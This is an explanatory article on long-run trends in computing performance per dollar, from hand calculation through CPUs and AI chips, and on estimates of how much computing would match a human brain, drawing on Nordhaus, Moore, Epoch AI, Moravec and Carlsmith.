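# Historical trends in computing performance and the pace of AI progress

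## What is compared when machines are measured against people?

Computing performance is the amount of calculation a machine does in a given time or for a given sum of money. People have kept records of it since mechanical adding machines, and have compared machines with humans for almost as long. Office suppliers timed calculators against clerks. Roboticists compared processors with estimates of what a brain computes, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now give the same tests to programs and to people. Forecasts of when machines will match people at most work often combine the two kinds of record by extending the trend in past performance to the year when it reaches some human level, so the result depends heavily on which level the forecaster chooses.

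### Sums, brains and test results

The oldest comparison times people and machines on a job that people already do. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) reproduces an example from 1909, in which a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs adding machine. The clerk was six times as fast with the machine, but the figures come from Burroughs, which sold it, and the machine still needed a clerk to operate it. Nordhaus uses hand calculation as the unit for his whole series, assigning a computing power of one to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

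Comparing a machine with a brain takes more steps, because a brain has no rated speed. Someone has to estimate how many operations per second would do the brain's work, then count what the machine does in the same unit. The two main units are MIPS and FLOP/s. MIPS stands for millions of machine instructions carried out per second. In the simplest case, it is the processor's clock rate divided by the number of clock ticks per instruction, then divided by a million. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of them done each second. A machine running at a trillion FLOP/s for a day does about 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP in total. There is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s, since many instructions only move or compare data.

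Researchers can also ignore speed and hardware and compare only results. A benchmark does this with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Chess ratings serve a similar purpose. On the Elo scale, the difference between two players' ratings gives the score each can expect against the other. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) lists the best chess program of July 2021 at 3547 and the highest human rating, reached by Magnus Carlsen in 2014, at 2882. Under the standard Elo formula, this 665-point gap means the weaker player can expect about 2% of the points. The exact gap is somewhat uncertain because top programs now mostly play one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses task length instead of a score. It measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, for a model to complete it with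 a 50% success rate.

One machine can get three different verdicts. Take a 1994 personal computer with a 486-DX4 processor, which ran at 100 million clock ticks a second:

- **Adding numbers.** At one instruction per tick, which is generous, the machine manages 100 MIPS. By convention the VAX 11-780, an older minicomputer, is a 1 MIPS machine, and Nordhaus rates it at about 150 million times hand calculation. So the 486 beats the clerk by something like 15 billion to one.
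- **Matching a brain.** The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimates for the whole brain start at around ten million MIPS. The 486 falls short by a factor of 100,000 or more.
- **Playing chess.** Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program on this hardware would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion of the time. That is roughly a tie with the best human alive.

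The chess program did not exist in 1994, so the hardware was sufficient years before anyone could make it play that well. "The machine" can mean a processor alone or a processor with the best software written for it, and the two can match human performance at quite different dates.

"People" is just as ambiguous. A human baseline is the measured score or time of people on a task, against which a machine is compared, so the result depends on which people are chosen. Nordhaus describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo between the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan and an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry. Each added 50 numbers of three to six digits. The champion averaged 75 seconds and the calculator operator 120. From this Nordhaus infers that the champion worked at about four and a half times the speed of hand calculation, which means the calculator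 operator worked at a little under three times that speed. But the lowest grade of licensed abacus user in the 1950s was only about 10% faster than hand calculation. The electric calculator was therefore much faster than the lowest-grade licensed user but slower than the champion, and the date when calculators overtook the abacus depends on which abacus users they are compared with.

Choosing the tasks raises a similar problem. Nordhaus says an ideal measure of computer power would weight each task by its economic importance, but he cannot build one because there is almost no information on what mix of work computers did in each period. The standard test suite for personal computers at the time included file compression, chess and simulations of air pollutants, without such weights. A benchmark score measures performance on the tasks in the benchmark, which may not represent "most work".

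### Growth rates and how to convert them

Much of the literature tracks price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys after correcting for inflation, rather than raw speed or scores. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), for example, collects series in both MIPS per dollar and FLOP/s per dollar. Authors report this growth in several notations, and a reader who confuses them can be badly misled.

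A quantity that grows tenfold every four years grows each year by a factor of about 1.78, the fourth root of ten, or 78% (AI Impacts gives the same rate as 77%). Tenfold growth is about 3.32 doublings, so the doubling time is 48 months divided by 3.32, or about 14.5 months. A quantity that doubles every d days grows each year by a factor of 2^(365/d), which is 2 when d is 365 and about 8.2 when d is 120.

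Economists often prefer logarithmic growth rates, which are the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A doubling every year, or 100% growth, is a logarithmic rate of 0.693, because e^0.693 = 2. The two notations nearly agree at 2 or 3% a year but differ at the speeds common in computing, where "50 percent" in a table of logarithmic rates means ordinary growth of 65% a year. Nordhaus uses logarithmic rates partly because they give equivalent rises and falls the same size. If the price of a calculation halves in a year, the amount that a dollar buys doubles. In ordinary percentages, these changes are a fall of 50% and a rise of 100%, but in logarithmic rates they are −0.693 and +0.693.

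| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Growth per year | Logarithmic rate | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 41% | 0.347 | 6.6 years |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 59% | 0.462 | 5.0 years |
| 14.5 months | 1.78 | 78% | 0.576 | 4.0 years |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 100% | 0.693 | 3.3 years |
| 4 months | 8.00 | 700% | 2.079 | 1.1 years |

### Three shapes of growth

All of these conversions assume exponential growth, or growth by the same percentage in each period. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios (1 to 10 is as far as 10 to 100), exponential growth is a straight line. In superexponential growth the percentage rate rises, so doubling times shorten and the line bends upwards. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential, passes an inflection point at half its ceiling and then levels off. Its formula is K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is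 the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the date of the inflection point.

Exponential, logistic and superexponential growth are hard to tell apart at the start. In the invented example below, every series begins at 1. The exponential series doubles each year. The logistic series grows at the same pace early on but has a ceiling of 100. In the superexponential series, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

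| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 96 |
| 7 | 56 | 128 | about 2,750 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,024 | no finite value |

The last entry is correct because doubling times that shrink by a constant fraction add up to a finite total, here ten years, so the formula fits infinitely many doublings into a decade. No physical quantity can double infinitely many times in a decade, so a superexponential fit must break down before its end date. Nordhaus reports that published estimates for the earliest calculating machines differ by as much as a factor of three. With errors that large, three years of data would not be enough to tell these curves apart, and five years would barely be enough.

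### What Moore's law said

Moore's law began as a claim about manufacturing costs. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, so each gets cheaper. Past a certain point, though, crowded chips fail so often in production that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 components per chip in 1965. He wrote that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

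Moore's original law concerns the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and Moore gave no figure for how fast computers would run. Components included resistors, diodes and capacitors as well as transistors. The familiar version, about transistors per chip, came later.

Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, traces how descriptions of the law changed. In the 1980s people described it as a doubling of transistors per chip every 18 months. By the early 1990s they applied it to the power of a microprocessor, and later in that decade to the computing power available at a fixed cost. The stated doubling period has also changed, which makes a large difference. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32. Tuomi argues that the law "never was valid". That seems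 too strong for the 1965 version, since he also concedes that chips up to 1975 followed the predicted trend relatively well, but it is a fair complaint about the popular versions. Mollick (2006) reaches a similar view from the industry's history, and treats Moore's law as a succession of different laws under one name, revised whenever the industry changed. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, remarks that the name had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a roughly straight line on semi-logarithmic paper.

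### Why a good fit is not enough

Extrapolation means extending a fitted trend beyond the data it was fitted to. Moore did it in 1965 with a handful of points, and ten years later the points still lay close to his line. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) separated the growth into its causes before forecasting again. Annual doubling since 1959 implied about a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in circuit and device design, mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but little wasted space remained, and Moore allowed at most another factor of four from that source. He therefore forecast a slowdown, to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

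Moore predicted that slowdown by asking what had produced the fitted line and whether each cause could continue, since the line itself showed no sign of it. A 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling roughly every 21 months, and in his 1995 review Moore found that chips had since kept close to the slope implied by those two surviving causes. The slowdown had begun immediately, several years earlier than he had forecast, because a line of memory chips he had counted on never reached the market as memories.

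Tuomi objects that the calculation treats the most complex chip on Moore's 1975 chart as having 64,000 components, when the chart puts it at about 32,000. The objection looks right, and it would cut the factor attributed to cleverness from 100 to about 50 without changing the argument. An error of a factor of two is easy to miss on a logarithmic chart that spans sixteen doublings, because it is only one step on the scale.

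Arithmetic alone rules out some extrapolations. In 1995 Moore plotted the semiconductor industry's sales against the output of the whole world economy. Sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on the same trend would reach 1% around 2005, 10% around 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. Growth had to "roll off", in Moore's words. The cost of equipment worried him more. A typical piece of production machinery cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968, and he expected it to reach $12 million within a couple of years. Exponential progress in chips had depended on exponential growth in spending, which revenue could not match for long.

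Money also affects how much a trend line's good fit proves. Mollick describes how firms turned predictions based on Moore's law into production goals, which helped make the predictions come true. Where that happens, a straight line partly reflects the goals companies chose and could afford. The trend may well continue, but only while companies keep paying for it.

Even if a hardware trend continues, performance may not keep pace with it. Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that exponential growth in computing power came with only linear gains in performance. On that pattern, a steady percentage rise in operations per second adds a steady number of rating points a year. A forecaster who extends the hardware trend to the brain's estimated speed therefore still has to show what a machine that fast could do.

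## How much has computing improved since people calculated by hand?

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimates that computing power per machine grew by a factor of about two trillion between 1850 and 2006, starting from a person doing sums on paper. The estimate is more reliable than one might expect for such a large number. But it averages almost a century of very little growth with six decades of extremely fast growth, so it is a poor guide to the pace at any particular time. The decade-by-decade series is a better guide, as are the messier studies that cover the years since 2006.

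### How to put a clerk and a Pentium on one scale

Nordhaus collected data on 253 calculators and computers, but he and a research assistant found performance figures for only 32 technologies from before 1940. He considers both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12 of those. There was little to find because fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed when the industry took off in the 1870s, so clerks must have done most of the world's arithmetic by hand.

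Nordhaus's figure for hand calculation draws on the 1909 Burroughs test (in which the machine made a clerk six times as fast), estimates by Moravec and tests he ran himself. The figure for the abacus comes from the 1946 Tokyo contest, in which the abacus champion beat an electric calculator at addition but only drew with it at multiplication and division. All of this evidence is about arithmetic, mostly addition.

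No single task works for the whole period. An adding machine from 1900 cannot run a modern test program, and the time a modern computer takes to add two numbers says little about what it is good for. So Nordhaus uses different measures for different eras and joins them up:

- **Addition time**, up to about 1944. Almost every commercial machine before the war could only add, so Nordhaus treats multiplication on those machines as repeated addition.
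- **Moravec's formula**, which needs only a few specifications that are available for nearly every computer back to 1940.
- **Knight's formula**, for 1944 to 1972. Kenneth Knight of RAND added the time a machine spends on input and output, and calibrated his formula to how real machines performed.
- **MIPS**, from 1944 to the 1980s.
- **Benchmark programs**, starting with one called Dhrystone in 1984 and continuing with the SPEC suites from 1993.

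Moravec's formula for computing power, in the form Nordhaus gives it, is

[6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The denominator is the average time per operation in a mix of seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator is roughly the amount of information each operation delivers, so a machine scores higher if it has more memory or handles longer numbers ("words") at once.

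Joining two performance measures requires a machine that both of them rate. In *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier draft of the study, Nordhaus (2002) scaled Moravec's formula so that the VAX 11-780 rated exactly 1 MIPS. He explains that later "MIPS" ratings are Dhrystone scores divided by the VAX's score. He sharply criticizes MIPS as a literal count of instructions, which is a poor measure of how much work a computer does because an instruction might be a quick addition or a slow division, on short words or long ones.

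Each link in the chain can introduce an error, and these errors multiply. Nordhaus checked some of the modern links and got mixed results. He compared two test suites for personal computers, WorldBench and SYSmark98, on the same 30 machines over eleven months. The suites ranked the machines very similarly, yet one showed performance per dollar improving by 24% a year and the other by 38%, and nobody he asked could explain why. Over 1992–2002, WorldBench gave 52% a year and his own index gave 62%. (These are logarithmic rates, as are all of Nordhaus's rates below.) A gap of ten points a year compounds to a factor of 2.7 over a decade and, if it stayed in the same direction, to a factor of 400 over sixty years.

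The better check compares a computer with hand calculation directly, without using the chained index. A colleague of Nordhaus ran 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds on a 1.7 GHz Dell. Under Moravec's formula, those times make the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion times in the chained index. Chaining has therefore not caused much drift, at least for arithmetic.

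Nordhaus's totals measure more than speed, though. With seven additions to each multiplication, the Dell is only about 50 billion times as fast as someone who needs 7 seconds to add and 80 to multiply. The other factor of nine or so comes from the numerator of the formula. A reader who only wants to know how much faster the arithmetic gets done should probably divide Nordhaus's totals by ten.

Nordhaus himself thinks the index understates the gain. Most of what computers did in 2006 was impossible in 1900 at any price, so an index based on today's tasks would show a larger improvement. His index also leaves out software and networks, which made the hardware far more useful. Both points seem right, but they concern how much computers are worth to their users, not how fast they calculate.

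### The gains, and the break around 1944

| Measure, 1850 to 2006 | Improvement | Logarithmic growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.05 trillion | 18.3% |
| Computing power per dollar, after inflation | 7.1 trillion | 19.1% |
| Computing power per hour's wages | 73 trillion | 20.6% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of ten, which implies that an hour's pay bought about ten times as much in 2006 as in 1850. The article's totals are not entirely consistent. Its abstract gives a range of 1.7 to 76 trillion, and its conclusion gives 2 trillion for the constant-dollar gain that the table puts at 7.1 trillion. This hardly affects the growth rates, because a factor of 3.5 spread over 156 years is less than one percentage point a year.

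The price here is the cost of using a machine for a period of time. Nordhaus assumes 10% a year for interest, 10% for depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, then adds operating costs where he has data on them. On that basis, a million seconds (278 hours) of hand calculation cost about $460 in 2006 dollars. The typical machine of 2000–2006 did the same work for about one seven-billionth of a dollar.

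Almost all of the improvement came after the Second World War. Nordhaus fitted a trend line to the cost of computing and allowed it to bend in 1945 and every ten years after that:

| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
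| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The rate of improvement before the Second World War is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s improved general computing ability perhaps tenfold over a skilled clerk. Then relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs all arrived within a few years. When Nordhaus estimated the year of the break in the trend, 1944 fit the data best, although neighbouring years fit nearly as well.

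The acceleration in 1985 is the only other change of pace that stands out clearly from the noise. Progress does seem to have slowed before then, but a second method, based on the median machine of each decade, places the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s. Nordhaus leaves its timing and cause open.

Fast growth in computing is older than Moore's law and did not depend on any particular technology, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to extrapolate the trend. Computing costs fell by 37% a year between 1945 and 1980, a period that began with vacuum tubes and ended with microprocessors. But the rate was never steady enough to extrapolate with much confidence. Someone in 1985 who projected the previous decade's trend would have expected a dollar to buy about nine times as much computing by 1995, but on Nordhaus's figures it bought about 1,700 times as much.

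Official statistics show much slower progress. The US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell by roughly 20% a year after 1969, while Nordhaus's cost of computing fell by about 50% a year. He gives two reasons: government statisticians price a computer's components instead of the work it does, and computers increasingly do more than calculate. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 chip cost $218, while the Dell computer built around it cost $809. But he calculates that excluding the extras would change the rate by only about three percentage points a year, so most of the gap must have another cause.

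### What happened after the mid-2000s

For decades, a chip's power consumption depended on its area, not on how many transistors it held, so chip makers could add transistors without making chips run hotter. This regularity, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004. Heat then stopped makers from raising clock speeds, so they put several processors ("cores") on each chip, which mainly helps with work that can be split into parallel pieces. Moore's law lasted longer, but *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) cites several studies that find it slowing too as transistors approach physical limits.

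Coyle and Hampton set out to continue Nordhaus's series. Using data from 2000 to 2022, they matched SPEC scores for central processors (CPUs, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers) with prices from retail and enthusiast websites. SPEC publishes "speed" scores, which measure how quickly a system finishes one task, and "rate" scores, which measure how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Rate scores fully count the work done by extra cores.

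Coyle and Hampton's tables label growth rates "%" but give them in base-10 logarithmic points, so a figure of 8.1 means that costs fell by about 17% a year. In ordinary percentages, the average fall in the cost of CPU computing across the four SPEC measures was 36% a year in 2000–2005, 19% in 2005–2015 and only 3% in 2015–2022. The last average is low because costs rose by about 15% a year after 2015 on one measure, the speed score for floating-point work (the kind that FLOP/s counts). Coyle and Hampton attribute this rise partly to demand from AI and other heavy computing. On the rate scores, costs were still falling by 9 to 11% a year. The sample leans towards high-end servers, so it may not describe laptops or phones well.

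Coyle and Hampton say the decline did not slow until the mid-2010s. This is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which the logarithmic rate for CPUs halves after 2005. In the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), they date the slowing to 2010. Their model could not determine when the slowing began, because they chose in advance the years when the trend could change, 2005 and 2015.

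Some computing has moved from CPUs to graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs were first made to draw video-game images, which requires many small calculations at once. Training an AI model does too, and since about 2010 researchers have increasingly used GPUs for it. If GPUs take over a large share of the world's computing, a slowdown in CPUs matters less. Coyle and Hampton did not know the share, so they tried several. Overall costs fell by about 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs made up 5% of computing by 2022, and by 17% a year if they made up 50%.

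AI Impacts had noticed a slowdown earlier. Its 2015 review of older studies found that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. Since the 1940s, tenfold growth had taken about five years measured in MIPS and 7.7 years measured in FLOP/s. Two of the MIPS studies use the same data from Moravec, so the agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts (2017) looked only at recent hardware and found that the cheapest GPU computing was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years. It used manufacturers' theoretical speeds, taken from Wikipedia, and archived price lists from Passmark, a benchmarking site. The Passmark data implied tenfold growth in 12 years.

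Grace (2017), who announced the result for AI Impacts, cautioned that it was shaky. The whole signal over six years may be only half an order of magnitude, which errors in the data could easily hide. She was also puzzled that progress looked slower even though prices were mostly below the old trend. She suspected bad conversions between measures or a burst of growth missing from the data.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found a more encouraging trend in a larger dataset. Across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is a tenfold increase about every eight years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports that rate for the leading chips used in AI data centres.

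The newest series, from Epoch AI, covers the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, including 24 chip models in all. Epoch AI divided the chips' combined performance by the total spent on them, and found that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, the rate is still 49%, far below the roughly fivefold annual growth in the computing used to train leading models.

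In doubling times, the estimates line up like this:

| Source | Hardware | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Mixed, mostly CPUs | about 1990–2015 | 1.2 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2000–05 | 1.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2005–15 | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2015–22 | about 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 2006–15 | 2.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 2015–22 | 3.7 years |
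| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs | 2011–17 | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs | 2006–21 | 2.5 years |
| Rahman | Leading AI chips | up to 2024 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold | 2023–25 | 1.7 years |

### Why the series disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about how to fit the trend. Coyle and Hampton took their GPU figures from Epoch AI, so the GPU rows for 2006–2022 and Epoch's row for 2006–2021 describe the same 470 chips. Epoch AI fitted a single straight line, while Coyle and Hampton allowed the slope to change in 2015 and found slower growth afterward.

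The choice of chips matters more. Among its 470 GPUs, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the 26 that AI researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years for those with the best performance per dollar in each month. It warns against relying much on the faster figure, because AI laboratories were spending more over time and buying better chips, which makes the trend steeper even if the chips on sale improve no faster. Any series weighted by sales needs the same caution, because a change in which chips people buy can move the average a lot. In the third quarter of 2025, buyers were still paying for Nvidia's H20, which had about a third of the performance per dollar of a standard H100, and also for Google's TPU v6e, which had nearly six times the H100's.

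Estimates of progress also vary with numerical precision, which is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store a number. Chips can use 64, 32, 16 or fewer, and shorter numbers take less work. AI training can use short numbers, so manufacturers have concentrated on those. AI Impacts found no progress in 64-bit performance per dollar over five years, but sensibly ignored that result, since manufacturers were no longer optimising GPUs for 64-bit work. In a 2019 study that Epoch AI summarises, Bergal found doubling times of 4.4 years at 32 bits, 3.0 years at 16 bits, and 1.8 years at 16 bits when the chip does a multiplication and an addition in one step. Epoch AI thinks the last estimate rests on too few chips (nine), and in its own data the 16-bit and 32-bit trends are about the same.

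Number format still matters for the newest hardware. In the announcement of its hardware database, Epoch AI reports that the raw number of operations per second has grown by only about 20% a year, with further gains from shorter number formats and from tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic in AI models. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, so it misses gains from shorter formats. The 2023–2025 series multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers, so doubling a chip's speed by halving the length leaves its score unchanged.

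The last major difficulty is that the estimates use different prices. AI Impacts mostly used launch prices. For leading data-centre chips, Epoch AI has also used the price of a complete eight-GPU server divided by eight. The sales-based series uses estimated purchase prices for the chip alone. For Google and Amazon, which did not sell their chips directly over that period, it uses what they paid to have them made. This makes their chips look cheaper relative to Nvidia's, whose price includes a large profit margin.

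Rental prices can move in the opposite direction from all of these. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the hourly rates that cloud companies advertise. The median rate for GPUs released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Someone who kept renting the same chips over those two years got less for each dollar, even though buyers who upgraded to newer ones got much more.

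The sources also disagree on price levels. AI Impacts noticed that the price axis in the 2001 version of Nordhaus's study differs from Moravec and other sources by about seven orders of magnitude (a factor of ten million). It repeated the warning in *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, a page that reproduces the data, but did not resolve the discrepancy.

A difference of units would explain most of the gap. Most sources divide a machine's speed by its purchase price, whereas Nordhaus divides it by the cost of using the machine for a second. He assumes that interest and depreciation come to 20% of the purchase price a year, spread over 2,000 hours (7.2 million seconds) of use. One second therefore costs about a 36-millionth of the purchase price, before operating costs, which makes a difference of about seven and a half orders of magnitude. If that is what happened, the axis label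 is misleading but the data may be fine. A constant factor would not affect growth rates in any case, but it would greatly affect forecasts like Moravec's of when an affordable machine will match the estimated speed of a brain.

### Has growth slowed?

Growth in computing per dollar has clearly slowed for CPUs. In Nordhaus's data for 1985–2006, computing per dollar doubled about every year. After 2015, it took six or seven years to double, even on the SPEC scores that fully count multiple cores.

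Whether GPUs and AI chips are improving as fast as earlier computers did depends on the period used for comparison. None of the estimates based on purchase prices matches the pace of 1985–2006, the fastest two decades on record. Over the whole period from 1945 to 2006, Nordhaus's average was a logarithmic 45% a year, or 57% in ordinary terms. Epoch AI's estimate for recent AI chips is 49% a year in ordinary terms, with a margin of error that includes 57%, so AI chips may well be improving about as fast as computers did on average over those six decades.

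The recent figure rests on only twelve quarters and, in effect, one change of product generation. Performance per dollar grew by just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Anyone fitting the trend in the summer of 2024 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. The growth rate is similar over a longer period, though. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, which is also roughly 49% a year. Much of this gain is specific to AI work and would not help a program that needs ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

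The energy needed per computation has also kept falling, a long trend often called Koomey's law. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that leading AI chips have doubled their operations per watt about every two years. Now that Dennard scaling has ended, that rate may matter as much as the price of the chips, because a data centre needs enough power to run them.

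Rental prices are the one measure on which progress may recently have reversed. In Sarı's index, the median advertised rate for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that rise must reflect the mix of chips listed, which changes from month to month and includes both a gaming card and Nvidia's most expensive data-centre models. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also reports surge pricing in the rental market. When demand exceeds supply, better chips do not necessarily make computing cheaper to rent.

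## How much computing would match a human brain, and when was it expected?

Forecasting AI progress from the price of computing requires an estimate of how much computing AI needs. The usual target is the speed of a human brain. Estimates range from about 10^12 operations a second to more than 10^21, with most between 10^13 and 10^17. Forecasters have used these numbers to predict that human-level machines would arrive at dates ranging from 2010 to the 2050s.

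### From a retina to a brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the piece of nervous tissue that roboticists knew best how to imitate. The retina, at the back of the eye, picks out edges and movement before the image goes on to the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying signals from one patch of the image, and Moravec took it to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the retina's work comes to

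1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec put the brain at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the size of the retina. Multiplying his estimate for the retina, 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the brain, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weak step in Moravec's estimate. He describes a retina of less than a square centimetre and half a millimetre thick, which is consistent with any brain-to-retina volume ratio above 30,000. The choice of what to scale by matters far more than a factor of three in this ratio. By his figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply by only 1,000 and give 10^12. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec explains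 that he switched from neuron count to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This assumes that larger neurons do proportionally more computing, which is a guess.

A rate of 10^14 instructions a second is 1,000 a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for a very efficient program that reproduces what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

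Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, using chips that could only play chess. A chess program on an ordinary computer took about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match it, or about one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the close contest as support for his estimate.

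The check proves very little, because nobody has measured how efficiently a grandmaster's brain plays chess, and one thirtieth was the value that makes the numbers agree. An efficiency of one third would put the brain at 10^13 instructions per second, and one in 300 would put it at 10^15. Neither efficiency seems much less plausible than one thirtieth. The figure of 3 million MIPS also depends on the software of 1997. With the modern program that could have matched Kasparov on a 100 MIPS computer of 1994, his efficiency would be one in a million. Applying the check to arithmetic would give an even less plausible result, since Moravec rated people's general-purpose calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS.

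Moravec's first estimate, in the early 1970s, was a hundred times lower. As he recalls, he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations a second. Other researchers thought this horribly pessimistic, because their machines ran at one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). His adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were already fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec estimated that an Apollo-scale effort could link a million of Intel's new one-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

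By the mid-1980s he had switched to basing his estimate on the retina. He scaled up by neuron count (evidently using different counts from those of 1998), got 10^13, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. The 1998 estimate requires ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, yet the expected date barely changed, because new data from the 1990s showed that the price of computing was falling faster than before.

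Moravec's forecast of 100 million MIPS in home computers "before 2030" was fairly cautious by the standards of his own chart. According to Moravec, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, and reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes 26.6 doublings. With a doubling every 18 months, his figure for the 1980s, that happens in 2030. With a doubling every year, which he thought he was seeing in the late 1990s, it happens in 2016 or 2017, and with a doubling every two years, as in the earlier post-war decades, it happens in 2043.

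### Other routes to a number

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is the most thorough attempt since then. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He puts most weight on the "mechanistic method", which adds up the computing power needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.

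Carlsmith's main calculation starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Each receives a signal, or "spike", between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. Carlsmith allows 1 FLOP for each at the low end and 100 at the high end, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He then checks whether anything else in the brain would need more computing than this. Deciding when each neuron fires takes another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, depending on the neuron model. Learning fits in the same range if it takes up to 100 FLOP per spike. He adds nothing for other signals, such as the peptides that diffuse between cells, because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely aimed.

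Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He acknowledges that his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent".

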